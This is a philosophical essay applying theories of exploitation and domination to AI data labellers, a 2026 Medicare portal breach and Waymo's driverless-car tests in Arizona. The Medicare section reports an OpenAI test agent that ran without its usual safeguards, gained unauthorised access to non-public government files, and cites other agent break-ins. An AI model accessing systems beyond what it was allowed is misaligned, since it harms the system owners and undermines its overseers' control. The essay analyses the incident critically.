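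In Arneson's next case, a husband insists that he and his unemployed wife watch horror films. Later she has a good job and he has no steady income, and she makes them watch romantic comedies. Arneson thinks her hard bargaining makes things fairer and exploits nobody. Vrousalis compares the couple to two people who take turns being each other's slave, one on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays, and says that both arrangements involve mutual domination. He rightly says it matters whether each of them backs up the arrangement with threats of beating or enslavement, but the comparison is unfair because Arneson's story contains no such threats. If domination includes a spouse's leverage over what to watch on television, the charge of exploitation becomes nearly as common as it was in Ferguson's bus example.

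In a third case, farmers take turns standing guard at night, and some residents refuse to contribute because they know the others will protect them anyway. Arneson calls this exploitation without power, while Vrousalis calls it unfair but not exploitative. Vrousalis changes the case so that the farmers who stand guard live at the edge of the village, where bandits would strike first. The people who refuse now have power over the guards, because their refusal leaves the outer farms in danger. If that power amounts to domination and the people who refuse benefit from it, they exploit the guards. This case resembles AI risk more than the pit case does, because some people save themselves trouble while others bear the danger.

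Vrousalis objects in turn that the fairness view misses genuine exploitation, and he uses Arneson's own version of Ant and Grasshopper as his example. Without a deal, Ant has a welfare level of 3 and Grasshopper has 2. Ant then sells Grasshopper some of his provisions at a very high price, which leaves Ant with 12 and Grasshopper with 3. Ant deserves more than Grasshopper and still has less than he deserves, so Arneson finds nothing wrong with the sale. Vrousalis answers that Arneson excuses predators who happen to be prudent. It is hard to be comfortable with Ant taking nine-tenths of the gain when his buyer is in dire misery. But Ant worked all summer to gather the food, which makes him more sympathetic here than in the case where he has shelter he could share without losing anything.

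The other charge is that the fairness view makes the concept of exploitation redundant. If "A exploits B" only means that A treats B unfairly, we could drop the word. Vrousalis describes a fugitive who hides under the sails of someone's boat and crosses the river on the rower's effort. She may be taking unfair advantage of him, but it would be strange to say that she exploits him. Vrousalis adds that if Arneson insists on keeping the word, he will call his own concept "shmexploitation" and argue that it explains more.

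This doesn't show that Arneson is wrong about what makes the pit case bad. A concept can pick out one kind of unfairness without naming a separate wrong, as "nepotism" does. Vrousalis has stronger evidence in the case of the person who owes a fair debt to a man who can lock her in, because a larger share wouldn't fix her situation.

### Exploitation as unpaid service

In the 2019 paper, Vrousalis describes exploitation as a "dividend of servitude", the benefit that powerful people extract by turning vulnerable people into servants. He says that in economic relationships we have to measure the service in labour time or effort. Let G be the labour a person gives in production and R the labour that went into the goods she receives. There is unequal exchange between A and B when A receives more labour than he gives (R > G) and B receives less than she gives (R < G). Unequal exchange is exploitation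 if and only if it results from A's domination of B.

Under this condition, some terrible treatment does not count as exploitation. Vrousalis imagines an owner with two slaves, one who produces a surplus that the owner takes and another who produces just enough to keep herself alive. The owner exploits only the first. A highwayman who holds a gun to his victim's head and then leaves without her purse has dominated her without exploiting her.

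A large payment can also end exploitation without ending domination, so compensation can matter on a domination account. In another of Vrousalis's examples, a lecherous billionaire offers a woman on an average wage $1 million to sleep with him. Vrousalis puts the average product of an hour's work in the United States at about $70, so the money represents about 14,000 hours of labour, in exchange for perhaps eight of hers. If the money came from the billionaire's own labour, then labour flows from him to her and he dominates her without exploiting her. If it came from exploiting other people, Vrousalis thinks he may be exploiting her too. He also doubts that any actual capitalist society could contain a pure case of domination without exploitation, because sex workers as a group give more labour than they get.

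Vrousalis's (2022) book *Exploitation as Domination* applies the theory to sweatshops, commercial surrogacy, and markets in blood, vaccines and organs. Cicerchia (2023), in a review of the same title, reports that the book treats exploitation as one-sided control over another person's purposive activity, meaning what she does in pursuit of goals. The book's central rule, the Non-Servitude Proviso, is quoted by Barn (2023) in *Exploitation and Domination in Application*. Under this rule, when people have to cooperate under a division of labour, none of them should have unilateral control over another's capacity to work, unless some special justification exempts them. An employer breaks the rule if he controls what a worker does, or how hard or how long she works, and she has no such control over him.

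### The workers who label disturbing text

Some of the people who help to build AI systems fit this account closely. To train software that detects abusive text, a company needs examples that people have read and labelled. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had contracted some of this work to Sama, an outsourcing company, whose employees in Kenya read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers told the magazine that the material had left them mentally scarred. Sama said its rate covered all its costs, and it ended the work early, in 2022. Other companies went on using Kenyan labellers, and in 2025 some of the labellers launched the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and mental health support.

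The labellers need a wage, the companies decide whether to offer one, and the companies profit from what the labellers produce. The exchange of labour also looks very unequal. At $70 an hour, $12.50 buys about 11 minutes of average American labour, so OpenAI gave up roughly 11 minutes of labour for each hour of labelling. This comparison ignores the lower prices in Nairobi, where a labeller's wage buys more than it would in San Francisco, and the other costs that Sama said it had to cover. Adjusting for these would probably not close the gap.

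The labellers accepted the job, and some presumably had other offers. Vrousalis wouldn't think this clears the companies. In the 2019 version of the pit, two people compete to rescue the same victim in return for a lifetime of work, one offering her $2 a day and the other $1. She takes the better offer, and he thinks she is still exploited. That seems right if both rescuers are using her helplessness. It would be less convincing in a labour market where employers had to compete hard for workers, because the workers' bargaining power would be much closer to their employers'.

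Labour time is also a poor measure of what was worst about the work. Nine hours spent drawing boxes around pictures of cats counts the same as nine hours spent reading about the rape of children. Vrousalis allows effort as an alternative measure, but distress isn't the same as effort either. The labellers also risked psychological injury, so they belong among the people exposed to risk as well as the workers. The labour account explains why their pay is objectionable better than it explains why a company should have protected them from what they read.

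### People who do no work for anyone

The pedestrian near a driverless car being tested, a patient whose records an AI agent accesses, and a household whose water supply a data centre depletes don't work for the developer. The developer appropriates no labour from them, so they don't meet Vrousalis's narrower definition of exploitation, and the measure of unequal exchange doesn't apply to them.

One could include them by stretching the idea of labour. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Vrousalis says that buying someone's blood or kidney can be exploitative without extracting any labour. But in the book, as quoted by Barn, he claims that "The reproduction of our blood and kidneys requires labour", since keeping a body going takes effort. A critic of driverless cars might then say that a company that endangers a pedestrian's body is drawing on the labour she has put into it.

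Barn's objections suggest that this is a bad idea. If maintaining a body is labour, an ordinary pregnancy looks exploitative, since a foetus gives nothing back. She also argues that the theory may imply that surrogate mothers dominate the infertile couples who hire them, because the couples can't have a child without using something the surrogates control. The stretched version also has trouble with risk, because a pedestrian whom the car narrowly misses has lost none of the labour that went into her body, even though the company put her in danger.

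The general definition is more promising. It requires no labour, and Vrousalis's 2019 description of exploitation as domination for self-enrichment is equally broad. The three conditions for relational vulnerability also fit. The pedestrian needs to be safe from the car, only the company can make the car safe, and the company can choose, within the law, how much safety to provide. Vrousalis imagines someone standing under a boulder while another person has a finger on the button that controls it. But his argument that exploiters dominate uses premises about economic vulnerability, and it needs several changes before it applies to these people.

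A critic first has to show that the developer uses the vulnerability of the people it exposes to risk. The passer-by makes money because the woman is in the pit. A car company doesn't profit from pedestrians' fragility, and it could test its cars more cheaply if pedestrians were harder to injure. So the vulnerability it uses has to be their lack of a veto, and the net benefit it extracts from them is what it saves by not needing their permission. The relationship also has to be systematic, which is easier to show for months of testing on the same streets than for a single accident.

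The claim about power needs changing too. Vrousalis defines power over someone as the ability to get her to do something, but the company doesn't need the pedestrian to do anything and only affects what may happen to her. A republican definition, under which someone is dominated if others could interfere with her unchecked, avoids this problem. Vrousalis rejected it in 2013 because he knew of no sufficiently robust account of which power counts as arbitrary. In 2019 he invited doubtful readers to substitute their preferred theory of domination, including a republican one.

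The critic then has to defend a broader claim about disrespect, since Vrousalis argued only that it is disrespectful to enrich yourself through someone's economic vulnerability. His conversation test helps somewhat. An ordinary driver can tell a pedestrian that they both use roads and both gain from a rule that lets people drive carefully. A developer would have to tell the person it put at risk that it went ahead because she couldn't stop it and asking would have been expensive. That is more embarrassing to say, though a developer with strong evidence that its system will save many lives, perhaps including hers, could give her a better justification.

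Even with these changes, the argument may not apply to the company in the opening example, which pays the strangers fairly. Suppose the developer that gains 300 by imposing an expected loss of 100 pays the strangers 200 without asking, and they would have given permission for that amount. It has saved nothing by denying them a veto, so it hasn't benefited from that vulnerability and hasn't exploited them. A republican would still say that it dominates them. If it pays less than they would have demanded, it exploits them even when the payment more than covers their expected loss. If some of them would have refused at any price, it gains from their lack of a veto whatever it pays, because asking them would have stopped the release. When a system puts billions of people at risk, some of them would certainly have refused.

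## The Medicare portal breach, and exploitation as abuse of dependence

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. The complaint has more to do with dependence than with price or labour, since the government had made no deal with OpenAI over the website and the people who rely on Medicare had done no work for the company. For a month, the government needed to know about the breach, and nobody but OpenAI was going to tell it.

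The political theorist Robert Goodin built a theory of exploitation around this kind of dependence. Under his theory, whether OpenAI exploited anyone depends mostly on whether it gained from the delay.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, and its security team had a record of it by 12 August.

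The government lost some time too. The email of 10 September went to a public inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects tip-offs about security flaws. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

The damage seems to have been slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The website doesn't hold individuals' private or financial data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the agent saw information including aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained to Sam Altman about the delay.

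On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, saying "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). He gave two explanations for the delay. The company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify people at once, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

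OpenAI agents had also broken into the American technology firm Hugging Face in July, and agents made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic had hacked other organisations' websites. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### The duty to protect the vulnerable

Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that vulnerability explains our special duties to others better than the common view that we take them on by agreement, as in promises and contracts. If your interests are vulnerable to my choices, I have a special responsibility to protect them, and its strength depends on how much I can affect them. Parents, for example, have duties to a baby who has never made an agreement with anyone. For Goodin, it doesn't matter how someone became vulnerable, and there is no important moral difference between harming her and failing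 to prevent the harm.

He applied this to exploitation in his 1987 essay "Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person", where he rejects the usual explanations of what makes using people unfair. If the unfairness were coercion, exploitation would be the same as theft. If it were taking without giving back, anyone who accepted a gift would be an exploiter. It can't be using people for your own ends, since a butcher and a baker do that to each other every day. It can't be using them without their consent, because at an outdoor event you may shade your eyes in a large spectator's shadow without asking him. The unfairness can't be harm either, since many exploited people gain from the arrangement.

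Goodin concludes that you exploit people when you play for advantage against those who have given up playing for advantage themselves, who are unable to play, who are no match for you, or whose grave misfortune gives you the advantage. In each case you should be protecting the other person, but you use her weakness for your own gain instead. Having more bargaining power than someone isn't exploitation unless you use it to extract a benefit.

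This helps with the case of the surgeon who makes a living from diseased livers. She protects her patients from the disease, so she hasn't breached the duty.

Dependence doesn't always leave people open to exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes four conditions that Goodin set out in 1988, all of which must hold before a dependence is exploitable:

1. The relationship is asymmetrical.
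2. The weaker party needs the resource that the stronger party supplies.
3. The weaker party depends on that particular party for it.
4. The stronger party has discretionary control over it.

Goodin used this idea to defend the welfare state. A poor man who lives on a rich neighbour's charity can easily meet all four conditions, but if he has a legal right to benefits, he no longer depends on anyone's discretion. Vrousalis says his conditions for relational vulnerability are similar to Goodin's, but he doesn't think exploitation requires discretion, because circumstances might force one person to exploit another.

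### Was the government dependent on OpenAI?

Australia had more power than OpenAI in most respects, since a state can investigate, regulate or prosecute a company, but it was the weaker party when it came to news of this breach. This fits Goodin's view, quoted in the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, that people are always vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats.

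Services Australia needed to know about the breach so it could fix the flaw before anyone else used it. Patients needed the news less, since the website didn't hold their records, and they mainly needed the agency to know. The agency was also unlikely to learn of it any other way. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI also had discretion over when to send it. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". The government is considering a rule that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. On Goodin's conditions, such a rule would help even if companies always meant well, because they would no longer choose when to report.

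The dependence was shorter than the headlines suggested, though. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the email, and dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. So OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, although it might have found out sooner by watching its agents more closely. It withheld the news only for the remaining 30 days.

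One could object that the government was partly to blame for its own ignorance. Albanese himself wanted to know why its systems had missed the intrusion. Goodin would say this doesn't matter, because the duty to protect people holds whatever made them vulnerable. Ferguson's *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) criticises this part of the theory on the grounds that if the stronger party must hold back however the weaker party got into trouble, the weaker party has less reason to stay out of trouble and can take advantage of the other's restraint. For example, an agency might save money on security because it expects AI companies to report whatever their agents break into. Kwon made a related suggestion that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites.

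The objection is reasonable in general but weak here. Criminals don't report their own break-ins, so the agency has plenty of reason to protect itself whatever OpenAI does. It also takes a company little effort to report a breach it already knows about.

### Gain or neglect

OpenAI could have failed in its duty without exploiting anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares medical students whose teachers insult them with hospital interns who work long hours for low pay. Nobody gains, in any ordinary sense, from insulting the students, so they are abused but not exploited. Hospitals or patients may well gain from the interns' work, so the interns may be exploited.

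Two companies might each wait 30 days to tell the agency about a breach. At the first company, the report sits in a queue while engineers try to work out what the agent did. At the second, managers hold it back until the agency has signed a contract with them. The danger is the same in both cases, because the agency's website stays open to attack for the same 30 days. But the first company is careless, while the second exploits the agency by using its ignorance of the breach to get the contract.

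Kwon's explanations put OpenAI closer to the first company. The strongest evidence for them is that OpenAI sent the email when it could probably have kept the breach secret by doing nothing. That counts against a plan to conceal the breach, though it is weaker evidence against the possibility that someone waited for a convenient moment. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which suggests they did not expect it to stay silent. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that its agent had broken into a government website by emailing an inbox for tip-offs, which was a very quiet way to disclose it.

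The delay may have helped OpenAI. Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after the email, so an email in mid-August would probably have prompted the awkward questions a month earlier. Goodin accepts that people can exploit others unintentionally, so the delay could be exploitative even if nobody planned it. But it's doubtful that OpenAI gained overall, because the delay became one of the main complaints against it and a senior executive had to fly to Sydney to apologise. If Vrousalis is right that exploiters must gain on balance, OpenAI probably doesn't count as one.

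OpenAI may also have saved money by watching its agents less closely in June. According to Kwon, it now monitors models in real time during tests, and Information Age reports that it is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing past incidents. But careless people nearly always save time or money. If that were enough for exploitation, every driver who skipped a brake inspection would be exploiting the pedestrians on his route. We can distinguish exploitation from carelessness by asking whether the gain came from the other party's dependence. If Services Australia had had an excellent alarm system, OpenAI would have saved the same money on monitoring, but it would not have had a quiet month.

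On the evidence available, OpenAI neglected the Australian government during those 30 days but did not exploit it, though messages between OpenAI's managers from that month could change this conclusion. A critic might have a stronger case against the test itself, in which OpenAI ran an agent without its usual safeguards where it could reach other people's websites. Like the pedestrian near a driverless car test, the owners of those websites could not veto the test, so the same argument for calling it exploitation would apply even if the agent had never broken in.

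### Protecting people by exploiting them

Vrousalis argues against Goodin that exploitation can't simply be a failure to protect. Suppose a killer is hunting a man, and a factory owner can protect the man only by hiring him on a sweatshop contract. An owner who hires him protects and exploits him at the same time. Vrousalis doesn't think the case is far-fetched, because labour markets protect many poor people from destitution by putting them to work for someone else's profit.

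Goodin's best reply uses his point about particular threats. The man is vulnerable to the killer, who threatens his life, and to the owner, who decides his pay and conditions. The owner protects him from the killer by hiring him, but this doesn't entitle the owner to abuse the second vulnerability. Similarly, OpenAI's email helped protect Services Australia from any criminal who might have found the flaw, but that protection would be no defence if the company had held the email back for profit.

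Vrousalis could insist that the owner can offer *only* the sweatshop contract. But if the owner makes a good profit from the man's work, he can afford to give some of it back and is choosing to keep it. If he makes next to nothing and better terms would close the factory, he has no discretion over the terms, and it's hard to see why we should call him an exploiter. Vrousalis would disagree, since he thinks exploitation doesn't require discretion, but Goodin's answer seems more plausible in this case.

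### Is Goodin a fair-share theorist?

Philosophers disagree about how to classify Goodin's account of exploitation. Vrousalis's survey counts it among the freedom-based accounts. Ferguson groups Goodin with Valdman because both object to taking excessive benefits from the vulnerable, which most straightforwardly makes Goodin a fairness theorist. Ruth Sample, in *Exploitation and Consequentialism* (2016), calls his account consequentialist, meaning that it judges conduct by its results. If only results matter, though, he will struggle to condemn a deal that leaves both sides better off. He could reply that how people come by their gains is also a result worth caring about.

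Ferguson's reading matters most here because, if he is right, Goodin can't offer an alternative to the fair-share account. Goodin's best answer is that the duty to dependent people comes before the division of shares. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, another blog post on the 1985 book, quotes him as saying that responsibilities to dependent people "both precede and constrain any bargain".

Suppose OpenAI had offered to tell Services Australia about the breach for $5,000. The offer would be outrageous, even though the agency would gain far more than $5,000 from knowing and the price might be normal, since organisations often pay outsiders who report security flaws. A fair-share theorist can say that the fair price was zero because the agency was entitled to the information. But then the price is unfair only because OpenAI already had a duty to tell, and the agency's entitlement explains the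 wrong.

Suppose an independent security researcher had found the same flaw, without breaking in, and asked for the same $5,000. Most people would see nothing wrong with that, although the agency would depend on the researcher just as it depended on OpenAI. Goodin can't distinguish the cases by pointing out that OpenAI's own agent caused the problem, because he says the source of a vulnerability doesn't matter. He could treat the researcher like the surgeon, who protects people for a living. But surgeons and researchers can overcharge. If the researcher had demanded $5 million, Goodin would need some idea of a fair price to explain why that was wrong.

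## Driverless car tests in Arizona, and risk imposed at will

Services Australia needed something from OpenAI, but the residents of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, needed nothing from Waymo except that its driverless vans not hit them. Waymo, which Google had spun out to develop driverless cars, began testing the vans on Chandler's streets in 2017 without asking the residents. According to Quartz's *I don't want to be their real-world mistake*, a van nearly hit a ten-year-old boy playing in a cul-de-sac, and his parents, Erik and Elizabeth O'Polka, turned against the company. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," Elizabeth O'Polka said.

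The New York Times' *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* reported at least 21 attacks on the vans in two years. One man slashed a tyre, and another waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver. Police gave Erik O'Polka a warning after several reports that he had tried to run vans off the road with his Jeep.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use the O'Polkas' complaint to argue that imposing a risk on people can dominate them even if nobody gets hurt.

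### What happened in Arizona

Maheshwari and Nyholm say that companies moved their tests from states like California to escape stricter rules. This is true of Uber. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars that lacked the proper permits, and the next day Uber put its cars on trucks bound for Arizona (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, 2016). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said, "California may not want you, but we do" (Associated Press, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016). His transport department boasted that Arizona required "no special permits or licensing" (Arizona Department of Transportation, *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016).

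Google, the company that upset the O'Polkas, had come eight months earlier, partly to test its cars in the summer heat. Shepardson (2016), in *Google expanding self-driving vehicle testing to Phoenix, Arizona*, described the area as a fourth test site, added to those in California, Texas and Washington state, so Google expanded into Arizona without leaving California.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, next to Chandler. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the causes. It also listed the state's insufficient oversight of the tests, the woman's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk. Arizona officials told the investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's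 *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the crash.

Maheshwari and Nyholm also write that the Chandler experiment "was ultimately put to a halt". Waymo's record contradicts this. The company launched a commercial taxi service in Chandler and other Phoenix suburbs in December 2018, as The Day reported in *Waymo launches nation's first commercial self-driving taxis*, and Waymo (2020) announced that it was opening fully driverless rides to its public customers on 8 October 2020. It paused some trips in March 2020 because of COVID-19, but BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that the rides without backup drivers continued. Maheshwari and Nyholm may have had Uber in mind, since Ducey suspended its tests days after the death and the company then closed its Arizona operation.

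The mistake doesn't weaken their argument. If anything, the true story supports it better, because the vans kept coming after the O'Polkas protested.

### The kind master

Maheshwari and Nyholm take their idea of freedom from Philip Pettit. On his view, a person is free in a choice if she can choose between the options and nobody else has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere. An enslaved man with a kind master is therefore unfree even while the master leaves him alone, though he would count as free during that time if freedom meant only that nobody is interfering.

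Philosophers sometimes put this in terms of possible worlds. The man can visit his sister today, but he couldn't in a very similar world where his master woke up in a worse mood. A free person could visit her sister in both worlds. This is what they mean by calling freedom "modally robust", and it explains why a low probability of interference doesn't reassure a republican. Even if the master is so gentle that he will almost certainly never say no, the man has no protection if he does.

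In a 1996 article, Pettit gave two marks of uncontrolled power, both of which come in degrees. Someone has such power to the extent that he can interfere *at will*, meaning whenever he likes and without needing independent justification, and *with impunity*, meaning without significant penalty or loss.

The first mark fits the early Arizona tests well. A company that wanted to test an unfinished car on public roads only had to register it like any other car. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that nothing required the company to consult the people who lived on those roads.

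The second mark fits less well, and they overstate it when they say that those who impose such risks have "full control and discretion". Uber lost its permission to test and settled with the dead woman's family, and federal investigators publicly examined its failings. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, although its backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Waymo could also have faced a lawsuit if its van had hit the O'Polkas' son.

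But the van missed him, and Waymo seems to have faced no consequences. Courts mostly make companies pay for harm, not for danger that never results in harm. Philosophers call such danger "pure risk", and a company can impose a good deal of it almost with impunity, even where the law punishes accidents severely.

### Power, dependency and arbitrariness

Maheshwari and Nyholm's Domination Account holds that imposing a risk on someone is dominating when it makes her safety depend on whoever imposes it, or when it is an exercise of arbitrary power over which safe options she has. A single imposition can be enough, just as a gunman can put a passer-by at his mercy in one meeting, but they don't claim that every imposition of risk is dominating.

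The first feature is a difference in power. Waymo could make the O'Polkas' street more dangerous, and the O'Polkas couldn't do anything comparable to the people who ran Waymo. Erik O'Polka's Jeep endangered only the backup drivers, who presumably had no more say over the tests than he did. But Maheshwari and Nyholm also say that two drunk drivers who endanger each other dominate each other as equals, so a difference in power can't be strictly necessary for domination, although they call it constitutive. Like Waymo, each drunk driver has power over someone else's life without that person's permission.

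The more a person would have to give up to get away, the more dependent she is. Someone learning to swim depends on a coach who exposes her to a little danger, but she can change coaches. To get away from the vans, the O'Polkas would have had to move house, or at least keep their son out of the cul-de-sac.

Power is arbitrary when those subject to it don't control it. How arbitrary it is depends on their safeguards against it, including how reliable the safeguards are and whether ordinary people can use them. The options at stake also matter, so power over whether a child can play outside is worse than power over something trivial.

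Maheshwari and Nyholm present their Domination Account as building on four others. Philosophers usually illustrate these accounts with a drunk driver who speeds past you or a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. Aaron James says that people have a basic interest in avoiding danger, especially danger outside their control. On the Domination Account, it is also objectionable for someone else to have that control. Rahul Kumar says that the drunk driver wrongs you by breaking a legitimate expectation that drivers will keep the risk within acceptable limits. He describes this as the driver taking your life in his hands, and the Domination Account is meant to explain why that is wrong.

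John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying death traps in her path. On his account, whoever imposes the risk narrows her safe options and claims an authority over her life that belongs to her. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that in cases like Chandler, the powerful party doesn't merely presume to have the power but really does have it. Maria Paola Ferretti also thinks risk reduces people's options, but she counts only the options they actually lose, whereas a republican also counts options that someone could take away.

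### If the cars are safer

The disagreement with Ferretti matters more now than it did in 2018, because driverless cars appear to have become safer than human drivers. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports Waymo's own figures for Phoenix through December 2025, which show 0.58 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 1.98 for an average human driver. According to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a crash rate 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its researchers cautioned that companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules, so the exact gap is hard to measure.

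Suppose a robotaxi replaces a car that a person would have driven, and is less likely to injure a pedestrian. On balance the company hasn't imposed a risk on her, so Ferretti would have little to complain about. A republican might still object. Suppose the chance of being hit on one street is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company can change it whenever it likes. On another street the chance is 2 in 10,000, and the residents control the rules that keep it there. The republican thinks that people on the first street are less free.

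Most parents would probably still choose the first street. That doesn't refute the republican view, since people can reasonably accept some domination in return for safety, but it suggests that they care about more than control. The case also challenges the account's focus on risk. If the company's power is objectionable even when it makes the street safer, the complaint is about who controls the risk, not the risk itself.

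### Who controls robotaxis in 2026?

Residents have a little more control than they had in 2018, but hardly any of it is local. The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires a company that wants to run a car without a driver to submit a plan for how police should deal with the car and a written statement that it meets the state's requirements. The state can suspend a vehicle that isn't in safe mechanical condition. But Arizona Revised Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2026) bars cities from imposing any "tax, fee, for-hire vehicle requirement or other requirement" on these vehicles or their operators. The police must hear comments from operators before changing their instructions for dealing with driverless cars. The Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles*, an official fact sheet on the 2021 law, mentions no such right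 for residents.

Cities elsewhere are in a similar position. Colorado law prevents Denver from issuing permits for the cars or demanding data from them, city officials explain in Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo certified that its technology was safe by ticking a box, and the state licensed its cars as "luxury limousines" because it had no form for driverless ones. California cities can't approve, refuse or tailor robotaxi services, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). San Diego's council could only pass a resolution asking for more safeguards, as Trevellyan reports in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026).

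A proposed ordinance in Minneapolis, by contrast, would require a paid human monitor in every driverless car, which Waymo says would amount to a ban, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026). Congress has not passed a national safety law for these vehicles, so cities that still control their own streets are using that power.

State regulators have power when they use it. In May 2026, Waymo announced that it was taking its cars off freeways after several had failed to recognise construction zones. It updated the software and began returning the cars to freeways in Phoenix on 29 July. A republican would attribute this to the company's good will. In November, however, California's regulators stepped in after two traffic incidents, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market (Weaver 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).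 People in Phoenix benefited from a check that California's officials had applied.

One could reply that Arizonans did have a say, through the people they elected. The 2021 law passed the state's House by 59 votes to 0 and its Senate by 26 to 1 (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2813*). Chandler's mayor was honoured that Google had chosen his city (*Google to test self-driving cars in Phoenix area*, 2016). Maheshwari and Nyholm deal with this reply too quickly when they say that state policy reflects the economic interests of companies and states, because a legislature that votes almost unanimously may simply agree with its voters.

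Still, Pettit wants people to have more than a vote every few years. They should also be able to contest particular decisions and get an answer. Until 2018, Arizona could hardly have answered a challenge about safety, because it had collected no information from the companies. Its power over the companies was also limited, since one that disliked its rules could move, as Uber had just done, more easily than the O'Polkas could.

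*How Arizona Is Driving the Future with Driverless Cars* (2025), from the Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for free markets, praises the same arrangement as a model that puts "freedom and innovation" above bureaucratic control. The freedom it describes is the operators' freedom from interference, whereas a republican theorist would ask about the freedom of everyone else on the road.

### Compensation and a say

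Maheshwari and Nyholm claim that people may remain dominated even after receiving money for the risk. Ferretti suggests compensating them with new options that increase their overall freedom, but the company would still have the same power over them. If Waymo had sent each household in Chandler a $1,000 cheque, it could still have doubled the number of vans the next morning.

The better remedy, they say, is to give people exposed to risk a role in deciding which risks they bear, or at least a way to challenge those decisions and hold someone responsible. They don't specify how this would work, and the details matter. If each resident had a veto, one household could keep every new vehicle off the roads, including ambulances. If the town had voted, the O'Polkas might well have lost. Waymo's spokeswoman, who was hardly neutral, said in 2018 that Arizonans had been welcoming, and most residents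 weren't throwing rocks at the cars.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests a test for whether people are still free after losing a vote. If they shared control of the decision equally, they can regard the result as tough luck rather than as the work of someone else's will over their lives. The O'Polkas could have seen the vans this way after losing a fair vote on them, but not when the vans came because Google liked the weather. An equal share of control therefore wouldn't guarantee them a safer street, or any change to it at all.

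### Children, janitors and frisbees

One of three objections Maheshwari and Nyholm consider is that their account leaves out children and animals. A parent who smokes in a small flat wrongs the children who live there, but Pettit's idea of freedom is about how adults should treat one another, and it would be odd to say that the smoke violates a baby's independence. This objection is more awkward for their main example than they notice, because the van nearly hit a ten-year-old. On their account, the father has a complaint about domination, but it isn't clear that his son does.

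They reasonably reply that risks can be wrong for different reasons, and that a failure of care may explain the cases involving children. But then the boy's complaint and his father's may be about different wrongs, and many people would think the boy's is more urgent.

The paper's second case raises another objection. In March 2020, janitors complained that their employers had sent them to clean offices used by people infected with the coronavirus, without telling them about the infections. Their bosses already dominated them, so perhaps the risk was only a result of that domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination comes in degrees and covers particular areas of life. A boss who controls a janitor's hours dominates her more if he also controls whether she is exposed to a virus at work, so the risk can add to existing domination. The Chandler case is simpler because Waymo had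 no earlier hold over the O'Polkas, so whatever power it had over them came from the tests.

The hardest objection is that everyday activities, such as driving or throwing a frisbee in a park, also put other people at slight risk without asking them. If the O'Polkas were dominated, it seems that we all dominate one another when we do these things. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that everyday risks may involve some domination, but that this is only a *pro tanto* reason against them, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The benefits of driving outweigh this reason, but they think the benefits that Erik O'Polka might eventually get from the tests in Chandler did not.

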